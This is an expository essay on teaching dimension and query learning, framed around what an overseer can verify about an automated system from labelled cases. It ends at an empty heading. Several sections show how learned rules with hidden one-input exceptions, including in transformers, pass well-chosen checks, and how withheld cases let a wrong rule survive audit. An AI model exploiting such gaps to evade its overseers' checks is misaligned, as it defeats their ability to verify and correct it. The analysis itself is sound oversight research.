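# Teaching dimension, query learning and what oversight can guarantee

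## The overseer as a teacher: the setting and its assumptions

Computational learning theory studies how much information and computation a learner needs to learn a rule from examples. In its standard setting, the examples arrive at random. Two lines of work give the teacher, who supplies the labels, a larger role. In the theory of teaching, a helpful teacher who already knows the rule picks the examples. In query learning, the learner picks the questions and the teacher answers them. A typical theorem in either line gives the number of examples or answers that is enough to rule out every rule except the intended one, and the conditions under which that number is correct.

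An overseer of an automated system is in much the same position as this teacher. The overseer can judge particular cases ("the system should have blocked that one") and wants some assurance about the cases nobody has judged, but usually cannot write the right rule directly into the system. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a teacher with the same limitation, who wants to automate the extraction of certain facts from web documents. This person recognises the right facts on sight and can point to good examples, but cannot state the rule in a form a machine can use. The paper also counts an attacker who slips doctored emails into a spam filter's training data as a teacher. The mathematics therefore covers the transmission of a rule from one party to another, whether or not the rule is good.

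The random-examples setting goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, let the learner ask the teacher questions instead. The teacher was still an oracle, a source of correct answers whose effort nobody counted. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, changed this by looking for the classes of rules that a teacher can teach to every reasonable learner with a small number of chosen examples. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, independently developed the same framework and gave the number of examples its current name, the teaching dimension.

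### A rule with four conditions

Suppose a system checks four yes/no conditions before it carries out an action. An input is one combination of answers, so there are 2⁴ = 16 inputs. We can write each input as a string of four digits. For example, 1100 means that conditions 1 and 2 hold and conditions 3 and 4 do not.

A concept, or rule, is a function that labels every input, here with "block" or "allow". The concept class is the set of rules the learner might end up with. In this example it contains 16 rules of the form "block if all of these conditions hold", one for each subset of the four conditions. The rule with no conditions blocks every input, and the rule with all four blocks only 1111. Computer scientists call such rules monotone monomials, and Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, also calls them monotone terms. The class contains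 only 16 of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible ways to label the 16 inputs.

The target is the rule the overseer intends, which in this example is "block if conditions 1 and 2 both hold" (say, the action deletes data and no backup exists). This rule blocks the inputs 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111 and allows the other twelve. The other 15 rules in the class are the alternatives to it.

The learner proceeds by eliminating rules from the version space, which is the set of rules that agree with every label so far. It starts as the whole class. Suppose the overseer labels 1110 "block". Any rule that requires condition 4 would have allowed that input, so those rules are eliminated and eight remain. Next the overseer labels 1010 "allow". A rule agrees with this label only if it requires condition 2 or condition 4, the two that 1010 doesn't meet. The rules that require condition 4 are already gone, so every remaining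 rule must require condition 2. Four rules are left: "2", "1 and 2", "2 and 3", and "1, 2 and 3".

A consistent learner always holds one of the rules in the version space, but it may be any of them. If the learner holds "2", it blocks four inputs that the overseer would allow. If it holds "1, 2 and 3", it lets through 1100 and 1101, which the overseer wants blocked. Both rules classify the two labelled cases correctly, so the overseer cannot tell from those cases which one the learner has.

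Goldman and Kearns required teaching to succeed with every consistent learner in order to rule out collusion. The example has 16 inputs and 16 rules, so a teacher and a learner could agree beforehand on a code in which each input stands for a different rule. The learner could then identify the rule from the first input alone, whatever its label. An overseer who does not know how the system generalises has no such code, so the strict requirement fits oversight rather well.

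### Where the labels come from

The overseer may choose the cases, for example by giving the learner a teaching set, which is a collection of labelled cases consistent with the target rule but with no rival rule. The learner may instead ask queries. In a membership query, it asks for the label of a particular input, such as 0110. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole rule, and the overseer either accepts it or returns a counterexample, an input on which the proposed rule and the target differ. If the learner proposes "block if condition 2 holds", then 0100, 0101, 0110 and 0111 are all counterexamples. Angluin allowed any counterexample to be returned, so a method counts as successful only if it works whichever one the learner receives. Finally, inputs may arrive at random from a fixed source, and the overseer labels them.

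A comparison by Zhu and colleagues shows how much it matters who chooses the examples. The learner has to locate a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, where numbers below the cutoff are labelled negative and all others positive. A learner given random examples needs on the order of 1,000, because the gap between neighbouring examples shrinks only as fast as their number grows. A learner that asks its own questions can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs about 10. A teacher needs two examples, one on either side of the cutoff and at most 0.001 apart.

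Two examples are enough only if the teacher knows where the cutoff lies, to within a thousandth, before teaching starts. An overseer who can only judge cases one at a time does not know this, and would need something like the learner's 10 questions to find out.

### Exact and approximate success

Exact identification means only the target remains, so the learner is right on every input. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a weaker requirement. Inputs come from a fixed probability distribution, and a rule's error is the probability that it mislabels an input from that distribution. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, end up with a rule whose error is at most ε.

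For a finite class, a short calculation gives the number of random examples needed. The running example uses ε = 1% and δ = 5%. A rival with error above 1% agrees with a random labelled case with probability below 0.99, so it agrees with m independent cases with probability below 0.99ᵐ. There are 15 rivals, so the chance that any with error above 1% agrees with all m cases is below 15 × 0.99ᵐ. This bound falls below 5% at m = 568, so any consistent learner meets the standard after 568 random labelled cases.

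But suppose 1100 and 1101 together make up 0.5% of the inputs. A learner that holds "1, 2 and 3" then has an error of 0.5% and counts as a success, although it lets through half the kinds of input the overseer wanted blocked. The 1% error limit also applies to only one distribution. If 1100 becomes common after learning ends, the guarantee no longer covers the system's behaviour. PAC success can therefore be close to worthless for a rule meant to stop rare and serious actions. For such a rule, an overseer would want exact identification or a distribution that puts substantial weight on the dangerous inputs.

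### Two measures of a concept class

The counting argument fails when the class is infinite, so researchers use the VC dimension instead, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the example of intervals on a line, where each rule labels the points inside one interval positive. Given two points, there are intervals that contain both, neither, or either one alone. Given three, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

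Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is PAC learnable, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and that any consistent learner then succeeds with

max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

random examples. The running example has VC dimension 4. The four inputs 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 each lack one condition, and a rule allows such an input exactly when it requires the missing condition, so every pattern of labels on the four is available. With d = 4 and the same ε and δ as before, the formula gives about 33,000 examples where the counting argument gave 568, which is the cost of a bound that holds for infinite classes too. (The theorem also needs some technical conditions on infinite classes. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) has an infinite class of dimension one on which a particular consistent learner fails. Finite classes are free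 of this trouble.)

The Littlestone dimension applies when an adversary picks the inputs. The learner sees one input at a time, predicts its label, and then finds out the true one. The dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, used cutoffs to show how much it can differ from the VC dimension. In a small example, the points are 1 to 7, and each of eight rules labels every point below some cutoff 1 and every other point 0. The adversary presents point 4 and declares the opposite of whatever the learner predicts, which leaves four of the eight rules consistent with the label. It does the same twice more, each time with the middle point of those whose labels are still undecided, and so forces three mistakes. With 2ⁿ cutoffs, the same strategy forces n mistakes. The VC dimension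 stays at 1, since no cutoff labels a higher point 1 and a lower point 0. When the cutoff can be any number between 0 and 1, the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

A learner that always predicts with the majority of the version space eliminates at least half of it with each mistake, so it makes at most log₂(class size) mistakes. The number of mistakes that can be forced, the Littlestone dimension, is therefore at most this logarithm, and Littlestone proved that it is at least the VC dimension. In the running example both bounds are 4, so the Littlestone dimension is 4 too. Exact values are usually harder to get. Those for intervals were unknown until Daga and Ramu (2026) worked them out in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*. For intervals on seven points, the Littlestone dimension is 4 and the VC dimension is 2. The obvious learner, which waits for a positive example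 and then searches for each endpoint by halving, can make 5 mistakes.

According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), the VC dimension governs mistakes on independent random inputs, and the Littlestone dimension governs mistakes in the worst case. A small VC dimension should therefore not reassure an overseer whose system faces people looking for its errors.

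### What the theorems assume

Five assumptions carry the guarantees. Only theorems about equivalence queries need the last.

1. The target is in the class. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) and most current work this goes by the name of the realizable setting. Suppose the overseer in fact wants to block when conditions 1 and 2 both hold or when conditions 3 and 4 both hold, which no rule in the class expresses. The labels "block" for 1100 and "block" for 0011 then leave a single rule, "block everything". A consistent learner adopts it, and the overseer sees no sign of trouble until they show a case that the system should allow. At that point the version space is empty.

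2. The class is known. Bshouty's learner knows which rules are possible, and a teacher who picks cases has to know it too, because a teaching set eliminates only the rivals that the teacher had in mind. If all 65,536 labellings were possible, then true labels for 15 of the 16 inputs would still leave two rules, and the overseer would have to label every input. With 40 conditions that is about a trillion.

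3. The learner is consistent. Many practical learners are not, language models among them. Zhu and colleagues give a small case: a teacher wants to convey the slope of a line through the origin. One correct point is enough for ordinary least squares, which fits the point exactly. Ridge regression, a common variant that pulls its estimates towards zero, comes out too flat. To get the right slope from that learner, the teacher has to supply a point that is slightly off the line. In other words, the teacher has to give a false label.

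4. Labels are true. One wrong label can be fatal, because elimination is permanent. If the overseer labels 1100 "allow" by mistake, the target drops out along with three rivals, and no number of true labels afterwards will bring it back. Angluin expected errors in any practical setting, some of them random and some the product of "some consistent ignorance or bias of the informant".

5. Acceptance of a correct rule is reliable. When the overseer answers "yes" to an equivalence query, that answer vouches for the rule on every input at once. An overseer who accepts "1, 2 and 3" has missed only two inputs out of 16, but those two are unsafe. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect correct answers of this kind from a human expert. Her substitute was to test the proposed rule on random labelled cases and accept it if it passes them all, with more cases for each new proposal. That is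 a task people can carry out, but the guarantee that comes with it is PAC learning and no longer exact identification.

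## Teaching sets: the cases that pin down one rule

In the running example, the labels "block" for 1110 and "allow" for 1010 left four rules in the version space. An overseer who picks better cases needs only three to identify a single rule: 1100, labelled "block", and 0111 and 1011, both labelled "allow". The label on 1100 eliminates the 12 rules that require condition 3 or condition 4, leaving "block everything", "1", "2" and "1 and 2". The input 0111 lacks only condition 1, so its label eliminates the two remaining rules that don't require condition 1, "block everything" and "2". The input 1011 lacks only condition 2, so its label eliminates "1" and leaves the target, "1 and 2".

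For each rival, we can list the inputs on which it differs from the target. The rival "1" differs on 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011, which it blocks and the target allows. The rival "1, 2 and 3" differs on 1100 and 1101. A labelled case eliminates a rival only if its input is on that rival's list, so a set of cases is a teaching set exactly when it contains at least one input from every list. Computer scientists call such a set a hitting set for the lists.

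The lists also show that two cases are too few. No input is on more than one of the lists for "1", "2" and "1, 2, 3 and 4", so each of these rivals needs its own case.

The teaching dimension of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest target. The overseer may use different cases for different targets, so this is the most cases it might need to teach any one target. For the 16 rules in the example, the teaching dimension is 4, because the hardest targets, such as "1, 2 and 3", need four cases.

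### Counting cases for simple rules

With 20 conditions there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs and just as many rules, yet three cases still suffice for the target "1 and 2". The overseer shows an input in which only conditions 1 and 2 hold, labelled "block", which rules out every rule that requires any of the other 18. The other two inputs are labelled "allow". One meets every condition except 1 and the other meets every condition except 2, so together they rule out every rule that omits either condition.

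Goldman and Kearns proved that the smallest teaching set for a target that requires r of n conditions has min(r + 1, n) cases. One "block" case shows that the target requires nothing beyond the r conditions, and r "allow" cases show that it requires each of them. Fewer "allow" cases are not enough. If the overseer shows only r − 1, at least one required condition fails in each, so we can pick one per case and form a rule that requires only those. This rule allows every "allow" case. It also blocks everything the target blocks, because it requires fewer conditions, so the cases don't eliminate it. The overseer also needs a "block" case to eliminate the rule that requires all n conditions, unless that rule is the target, in which case the n "allow" cases are enough.

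The number of cases thus grows with the length of the rule, while the number of inputs doubles with every added condition. Goldman and Kearns found similarly small numbers of cases for several other classes. Table entries that do not depend on the target give the number for the hardest target.

| Rules in the class | Size of the smallest teaching set |
|---|---|
| Block if r chosen conditions, out of n, all hold | min(r + 1, n) |
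| The same, but a rule may also require that a condition fails | min(r + 2, n + 1) |
| Block if at least one of k groups of conditions holds in full, where the groups list ℓ conditions in total | at most ℓ + k |
| The same with k groups, where a group may require that a condition fails, but no condition appears in two groups | between n and n + 2k |
| Decision lists ("if condition 3 holds, block; otherwise, if condition 1 holds, allow; …") | between n and 2n − 1 |
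| Boxes on a grid in d dimensions, with every point inside labelled positive | 2d + 2 |

The last entry gives six cases for a rectangle on a two-dimensional grid, however large the grid. The overseer shows two opposite corners of the rectangle and, for each corner, the two adjacent points just outside the rectangle.

Goldman and Kearns also proved a bound for any class that is closed under "exclusive or", meaning that if two rules are in the class, so is the rule that blocks wherever exactly one of them blocks. In such a class, any case that eliminates a rival eliminates at least half of those that remain, so ⌊log₂(|C| − 1)⌋ + 1 cases are enough for a class of |C| rules. For example, four cases are enough for the class of 16 rules of the form "block if an odd number of these conditions hold".

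Classes this easy to teach are rare. *Modal Fragments* (Bezhanishvili, ten Cate and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules written as formulas built from a fixed set of logical connectives. If the connectives can express only "and" rules, only "or" rules or only "odd number" rules, along with "always" and "never", then n + 1 cases are enough to teach any rule over n conditions. If they can express more than this, no polynomial in the number of conditions and the length of the formula bounds the number of cases needed.

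### One exception anywhere

Now suppose that each of the 16 original rules may give the opposite label on any one input, as an exception. The class then has at most 16 × 17 = 272 rules, still a tiny share of the 65,536 labellings. The target is still "1 and 2" with no exception.

The target now has a rival that differs from it only on 0000, another that differs only on 0001, and so on through all 16 inputs. Each of these rivals has a list with a single entry, and a hitting set has to contain every one of them. The overseer must label all 16 inputs, or all 1,048,576 if there are 20 conditions. (If one is missing, the learner may hold the rule with its exception exactly there.)

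The old teaching set no longer rules out every wrong rule in this class. After seeing 1100, 0111 and 1011, the learner could still hold "1, except on 1011", which agrees with all three labels but wrongly blocks 1000, 1001 and 1010. One permitted exception can therefore make a rule fit the teaching set even when the rule is wrong on several other inputs.

The need for extra cases has little to do with how many rules there are. Lee, Servedio and Wan, in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, give a method for building teaching sets that produces 1100, 0111 and 1011 for the running example. Their proof shows that these cases eliminate every rival that is monotone, meaning that meeting an additional condition never changes "block" to "allow". If 1100 is blocked, a monotone rule blocks all four inputs in which conditions 1 and 2 hold. If 0111 and 1011 are allowed, it allows the other twelve.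 There are 168 monotone rules on four conditions, and these three cases rule out all but the target. Teaching the same target within a class of just 17 rules, the target and its 16 one-exception variants, takes 16 cases.

The choice between teaching sets of equal size matters. Goldman and Kearns's recipe uses 1000 and 0100 as the "allow" cases. The resulting set is enough against the original 15 rivals, but the rule "1 and 2, or 3 and 4" also fits it. An overseer who is unsure of the class would do better with 0111 and 1011, which exclude that rule without adding cases.

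So most of what the overseer learns from a teaching set comes from the limits on the class of rules. Three labels settle the other 13 inputs only because every rule that would label those inputs differently is either outside the class or wrong on one of the three. A report that a system has passed a well-chosen set of cases is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the system could not have learned a rule with exceptions.

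### Ordinary classes that contain exceptions

Ordinary classes also contain one-exception rivals. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies circuits of threshold gates, each of which adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set level. If a circuit of depth at least two computes the target rule with s gates, and the class contains all circuits of the same depth with s + 1 gates, the spare gate can recognise any single input and, through a large enough weight, override the circuit's output on it. The larger class therefore has a one-exception rival for every input, and the overseer has to label all 2ⁿ inputs to pin down the target. This holds for every target that s gates can compute, including some that needed only polynomially many cases in the smaller class.

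They proved the same for an idealised form of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The enlargement in this case is one extra attention head in the last layer and six extra coordinates in the network's internal state. Tolerating a few mistakes doesn't help much, because the number of cases needed is still exponential if the overseer accepts any rule with at most polynomially many errors. Certifying a fixed error rate can take fewer cases, but a 1% error rate on 1,048,576 inputs allows more than 10,000 mistakes.

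These are worst-case results, and training might never produce a rival rule with a single hidden exception. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore also trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions. The models passed extensive checks without an error, but some still made mistakes on a larger test set, often on inputs that differed between models. This is some evidence that rules with scattered exceptions occur in practice, though only for one task.

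If inputs are continuous, there may be no finite set of cases that pins down the rule. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) treats ReLU networks, whose output is made up of straight pieces. With three hidden units, such a network can output zero everywhere except for a spike narrow enough to fit between any two neighbouring test points, so the tests cannot distinguish it from a network that always outputs zero. The paper also proves that finitely many points identify networks with analytic activations. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so these networks cannot produce such a spike.

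Some monotone rules are hard to teach. Goldman and Kearns asked whether the teaching dimension of small monotone circuits grows only polynomially, and Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that it does not. Even formulas built from "and" and "or", with length polynomial in the number of conditions, have exponential teaching dimension.

A proof by Lee and colleagues explains why all the cases are needed. If the target rule is to block an input when it meets conditions "1 and 2, or 3 and 4", it allows 1010, which meets only conditions 1 and 3. A rival rule that adds "or 1 and 3" blocks 1010 but agrees with the target on every other input, because meeting any further condition would complete one of the target's own pairs. The inputs 1001, 0110 and 0101 each have a similar rival, so the overseer must show all four inputs to rule out these rivals.

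With 40 conditions arranged in 20 pairs, 2²⁰ (1,048,576) inputs contain exactly one condition from each pair. The overseer must show all of them to exclude rivals that have 21 alternatives when the target has 20. If the overseer knew that the learner never uses more than 20 alternatives, 60 cases would be enough. This limit helps because a teacher can show that another alternative is needed, but cannot show with only a few cases that there are no more. The 60 comes from the entry ℓ + k in the table above, which Goldman and Kearns stress holds only if the learner knows k.

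Points systems have the same problem. These rules give each condition a weight and block when the total reaches a threshold. If the target gives each of 20 conditions one point and has a threshold of 10.5, it blocks when 11 or more conditions are met. Raising the weights of ten conditions to 1.05 produces a rule that differs from the target on a single input, because those ten together reach 10.5 and no other set of ten does. *Learning Read-Once Functions Using Subcube Identity Queries* (2010) uses this construction to bound the number of questions a learner must ask. It also shows that a teaching set needs at least 184,756 cases, because there are that many ways to choose ten conditions out of 20 and each choice produces a rule that only its own case can rule out.

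Typical targets are much easier to teach. Lee and colleagues proved that for rules with at most s alternatives over n conditions, the average size of the smallest teaching set is on the order of n times s, because nearly all rules in the class use the full allowance of alternatives and those rules are easy to teach. For points systems, the average is at most on the order of n², a result they credit to Anthony and colleagues. These averages may not reassure an overseer much, because they count every rule in the class equally and an overseer's target is not a random draw. The target is probably simpler than most of the rules the learner could represent, and the hard targets above are among the rules that leave part of the allowance unused.

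### Why a small VC dimension is not enough

The VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs, but it doesn't limit the size of teaching sets. Take the class containing the rule "never block" and, for each of the 16 inputs, the rule "block only this input". No rule in this class blocks two inputs, so the VC dimension is 1. To teach "never block", however, the overseer has to label all 16 inputs, because any input left unlabelled could still be the one that a rival rule blocks. Goldman and Kearns used the same class with the labels swapped, and they noted that no class with the same number of rules can need a larger teaching set. In a class of |C| rules, each rule has |C| − 1 rivals, and one case is enough to rule out each rival.

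The gap arises because PAC learning tolerates an error on a single rare input and exact identification does not.

The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. Goldman and Kearns describe a class of, for example, 16 rules in which each rule labels positive one input that every other rule labels negative. That one labeled input is enough to teach the rule. The class also has four more inputs, which rule number i labels with the four binary digits of i, for i from 0 to 15. Together the rules label those four inputs in every possible way, so the VC dimension is at least 4.

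In *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015) give cutoffs on the rational numbers as an example of an infinite class. The VC dimension is again 1, but no rule in the class has a finite teaching set, because any finite number of cases leaves a gap around the cutoff where other cutoffs fit. The two examples that were enough earlier gave the cutoff only to within 0.001.

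Adding or removing a single rule can also change the teaching dimension greatly. Without "never block", the class above has teaching dimension 1, because each remaining rule needs only the input that it blocks. By contrast, removing one rule can lower the VC dimension by at most 1. *Massive Online Teaching to Bounded Learners* (Juba and Williams, 2013) mentions a more natural case. Rules that require some conditions to hold and others to fail are easy to teach, as the table shows. Adding "never block" to them, a change that an overseer would hardly notice, raises the teaching dimension to 2ⁿ. For every input, some rule blocks that input alone, such as "1 and 2 hold, 3 and 4 fail", so teaching "never block" requires showing all 2ⁿ inputs.

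Researchers have proposed less demanding measures. Recursive teaching starts with the rules that are easiest to teach. Once those have their teaching sets, each remaining rule only has to be distinguished from the others that remain. For the class above this gives 1, since "never block" comes last and needs no cases. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) reports that this measure is at most quadratic in the VC dimension, and *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) proves a tighter bound for another relaxed measure on finite classes. But recursive teaching only works if the learner follows the scheme. When the teacher shows it no cases, the learner must conclude "never block", because a teacher with any other target would have shown a blocked input. A learner that only looks for a rule consistent with the cases it has seen would not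 draw that conclusion.

### Finding a smallest teaching set

A small teaching set may be hard to find even when one exists. When the class is written out as a full table of rules and labels, finding a smallest teaching set is the same problem as minimum set cover, the problem of covering a collection of objects with as few of the given sets as possible. The objects are the rivals, and each input covers the rivals it eliminates. Goldman and Kearns and, independently, Shinohara and Miyano proved that this problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method exists only if P = NP. Servedio showed that even computing the size of the smallest teaching set is NP-hard for a class with a natural description, in which a rule blocks when two points systems both reach their thresholds.

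For an overseer, the difficulty of finding the smallest teaching set matters less than the size of that set. A greedy method, which always adds the case that eliminates the most remaining rivals, produces a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. In the running example, it starts with 1100, which eliminates 12 of the 15 rivals, and ends with three cases, the fewest possible. But the method needs a list of all the rivals, which is impractical when there are a million of them and hopeless for a neural network. It also doesn't help when even the smallest teaching set is enormous.

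### Learners with limited memory

All these counts come from requiring teaching to succeed with every consistent learner, however strange or powerful. Real learners have limited memory and computing power, so perhaps a single, shorter sequence of cases could teach all such learners. Juba and Williams set out to answer this question.

Teaching a set of learners can require showing them every input, even when each learner is very simple. Suppose that for each input z, one learner starts with the rule "block only z" and changes its rule only when a label proves it wrong. If it sees z labelled "allow", it switches to "never block". If it sees some other input labelled "block", it switches to "block only" that input. Such a learner needs only n + 1 bits of memory and very simple circuits. But a sequence that teaches "never block" to all of these learners must contain every input, because a learner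 that never sees its z goes on blocking it.

Counting the learner's mistakes gives a different result. Juba and Williams proved that when inputs arrive uniformly at random, a consistent learner with s bits of memory eventually learns the target exactly, and with probability at least 1 − δ it makes at most on the order of s × (n + log(1/δ)) mistakes.

The proof depends on the learner having little memory. Call an input settled if the learner's current memory guarantees that it will label that input correctly from now on. Every mistake is on an unsettled input and settles it. If s mistakes settle less than a quarter of the unsettled inputs, all s must have fallen within that small part. For any particular final state of the memory, this has probability at most (1/4)ˢ. The memory has only 2ˢ possible states, so the probability of ending in any such state is at most 2ˢ × (1/4)ˢ = 2⁻ˢ. So s mistakes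 nearly always settle at least a quarter of the unsettled inputs. After about 2.4n such rounds, less than one unsettled input is left.

A learner that makes few mistakes may still need to see many cases. With 20 conditions, it takes about 15 million random inputs on average before each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs has come up at least once, and no one can tell when the learner has made its last mistake. The result is therefore useful where labels are easy to get and errors do serious harm. It is less useful to an overseer who has to judge each case to label it, because labels are then what is scarce.

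Teaching is easier when the teacher knows how the particular learner works. A sequence of on the order of n × s cases is then enough for exact identification, which Juba and Williams sum up as "there are no slow learners, only bad teachers". They show that such a sequence exists but don't give a practical way to find it. For the learner that starts with "block only z", the single case z, labelled "allow", is enough, but the overseer has to know z to choose it.

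## Overseers who choose which cases to show

The cases 1100, 0111 and 1011 identify the rule "1 and 2" only if the learner sees all three. If the overseer leaves out 0111, the remaining labels, "block" for 1100 and "allow" for 1011, fit both "2" and "1 and 2". These two rules disagree on the four inputs that meet condition 2 but not condition 1, a quarter of all inputs. A learner that adopts "2" blocks all four needlessly.

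If the overseer leaves out 1100 instead, the two "allow" cases still show that the target requires conditions 1 and 2, but no case shows that it requires only those. The learner may then hold "1, 2, 3 and 4", which blocks only 1111 and lets through three of the four inputs the overseer wanted blocked. In this class, a missing "allow" case can therefore cause too much blocking, while a missing "block" case can cause too little. An overseer who must drop a case and fears dangerous actions more than needless refusals should drop an "allow" case.

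### What a truthful overseer can hide

If an overseer gives only true labels, the target always survives, but so does every rival that agrees with it on the cases shown. An overseer who wants a particular rival to survive only has to withhold the inputs on which it differs from the target. For the rival "1, 2 and 3", those inputs are 1100 and 1101. Even if the overseer shows the other 14 inputs with true labels, the learner may still hold this rule, which misses half of the inputs it should block.

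How easily an audit can detect this depends on the class. With 20 conditions, "1, 2 and 3" differs from the target on 131,072 inputs, an eighth of the total, and no rival in the class differs on fewer. The overseer would have to hide all of these inputs, and an auditor who drew 100 inputs at random would have less than a two in a million chance of missing them all. If the class allows one-exception rules, the overseer has to hide only one input, and the same audit has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

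Withholding cases can also help a learner. *Teaching with IMPACT* (Trimbach and Littman, 2019) studies a teacher who can only withhold cases. The teaching cases and the later test cases come from the same random source. The teacher cannot invent, relabel or reorder cases, and the learner gets no information about which cases the teacher withheld or how many. After each round of teaching, the learner can add the rule it has just learned to its stock of conditions.

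A teacher can teach the target "1 and 2, or 3 and 4" in three rounds to a learner that can handle only one "and" or one "or" at a time. In the first round, the teacher withholds the four inputs on which conditions 3 and 4 both hold. On the other twelve, the true label is "block" exactly when 1 and 2 hold, so the learner picks up "1 and 2". In the second round, the teacher withholds the inputs on which 1 and 2 both hold, and the learner picks up "3 and 4". In the third, the teacher shows everything, and the learner only has to join the two with "or". Trimbach and Littman use schemes like this to teach general Boolean formulas, as well as certain circuits and automata. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can PAC learn any of these from random cases alone.

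The teacher has to know how the target is built, because withholding the right cases in the first round means knowing that "3 and 4" is one of its parts. An overseer who can only judge cases doesn't know this. And if teaching stops after the first round, the learner holds "1 and 2" and allows 0011, 0111 and 1011, all of which it should block. Up to that point, a helpful teacher and one who wants to hide half the rule show the learner exactly the same cases. (An overseer who answers a query with "I don't know" at least reveals which case is missing.)

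### Learners that read meaning into the choice

So far the learner has used only the labels. People who know they are being taught usually also learn from the teacher's choice of cases. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with four conditions, where a rule may require some conditions to hold and others to fail. Each case is written as four digits, with 1 for a condition that holds and 0 for one that fails. The teacher labels 0100 and 0111 positive, which here means "block". Most people would presumably guess that the rule is "condition 1 fails and condition 2 holds". The labels also fit "condition 1 fails", "condition 2 holds" and "block everything", but a helpful teacher would have varied condition 1 or 2 between the cases if it didn't matter.

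Recursive teaching turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure. It sets aside the easiest rules first, so that each later rule has to be distinguished only from those that remain. Among the 16 rules of the running example, "block everything" is set aside first, because the label "block" for 0000 identifies it. The label "block" for 1000 is then enough to identify "1", and the other one-condition rules are identified in the same way. Once these are set aside, the label "block" for 1100 identifies "1 and 2", and 0111 and 1011 are not needed. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of cases needed to identify any rule in this process. Here it is 1, whereas the ordinary teaching dimension is 4. For rules over n conditions that may also require conditions to fail, with "never block" included, Zilles and colleagues found a recursive dimension of 2 for any n, compared with an ordinary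 dimension of 2ⁿ.

Preference-based teaching describes such a scheme from the learner's side. The learner ranks the rules and adopts the highest-ranked one that fits the cases, so the overseer only has to rule out rivals that rank above the target. A recursively taught learner ranks a rule higher the later the procedure sets it aside. In the running example, it prefers rules with more conditions. Zilles and colleagues proved that, for a finite class, no other order of setting rules aside reduces the largest number of cases any rule needs below the recursive dimension.

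The savings can be very large. Take the class of "never block" and the rules that block a single input, but with 1,000 inputs instead of 16, so that either no input is dangerous or exactly one is. To teach "never block", the overseer needs 1,000 cases in ordinary teaching but none in recursive teaching, because that rule is left until last. In a related scheme, which Zilles and colleagues call subset teaching, the overseer shows one safe input. The learner concludes that the other 999 are safe too, since an overseer who knew of a dangerous input would have shown that one instead.

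Both schemes need fewer cases because they give the learner a default. The learner assumes the rule that is hardest to teach unless a case contradicts it, and here that rule is "nothing is dangerous". If we swap the labels, so that either everything is dangerous or exactly one item is safe, the same procedures make "everything is dangerous" the default. The default depends on which rules are in the class, not on which mistake would be worse. An overseer who cares more about one kind of mistake would have to choose the ranking for that reason and show more cases as a result.

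### A test for collusion

Goldman and Kearns ruled out collusion by requiring teaching to succeed with every consistent learner. Recursive teaching drops that requirement, so it needs another way to distinguish a sensible reading of the cases from a secret code. The usual test, from Goldman and Mathias (1996), requires that the teacher's labels be true and that the learner still reach the target whatever other correctly labelled cases are added.

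A code in which 1110 stands for "1 and 2" and 1111 stands for "1" fails this test. Both rules block both inputs, so a learner that sees the two together can't tell which one was the message. Recursive teaching always passes the test, but Zilles and colleagues use a cutoff rule to show that subset teaching can fail it. We can picture the rule as three items in order of increasing risk. The overseer may convey "items 2 and 3 are dangerous" by showing that item 1 is safe, and "only item 3 is dangerous" by showing that item 3 is dangerous. An overseer who means the second rule but also shows that item 1 is safe has sent both messages.

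In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) looked for the scheme that passes the test with the fewest cases. In their no-clash teaching, each rule gets a set of true cases, and for any two rules at least one case in the two sets must tell them apart. Ordinary teaching requires the target's own cases to exclude every rival, but here the distinguishing case can be in the rival's set instead, because the learner can reject a rival on the grounds that an overseer who meant it would have shown something else. The no-clash dimension is the size of the largest set when the sets are chosen to make that size as small as possible. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that no scheme that passes the test can have a smaller dimension.

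A scheme can pass and still be an arbitrary convention. Suppose there are two items and each may be safe or dangerous, which gives four rules. Ordinary and recursive teaching both need two cases here. No-clash teaching needs one, and there is more than one way to do it:

| What is true | Case shown under convention A | Case shown under convention B |
|---|---|---|
| Both items are safe | Item 2 is safe | Item 1 is safe |
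| Only item 2 is dangerous | Item 1 is safe | Item 2 is dangerous |
| Both items are dangerous | Item 2 is dangerous | Item 1 is dangerous |
| Only item 1 is dangerous | Item 1 is dangerous | Item 2 is safe |

Neither convention has a clash, but a learner that sees "item 1 is safe" concludes under convention A that item 2 is dangerous and under convention B that it is safe. The case contains no information about item 2, so the overseer and the learner must have agreed on a convention beforehand. In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) prove that every class of at most five rules has a clash-free convention that needs only one case per rule.

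### No-clash teaching and the VC dimension

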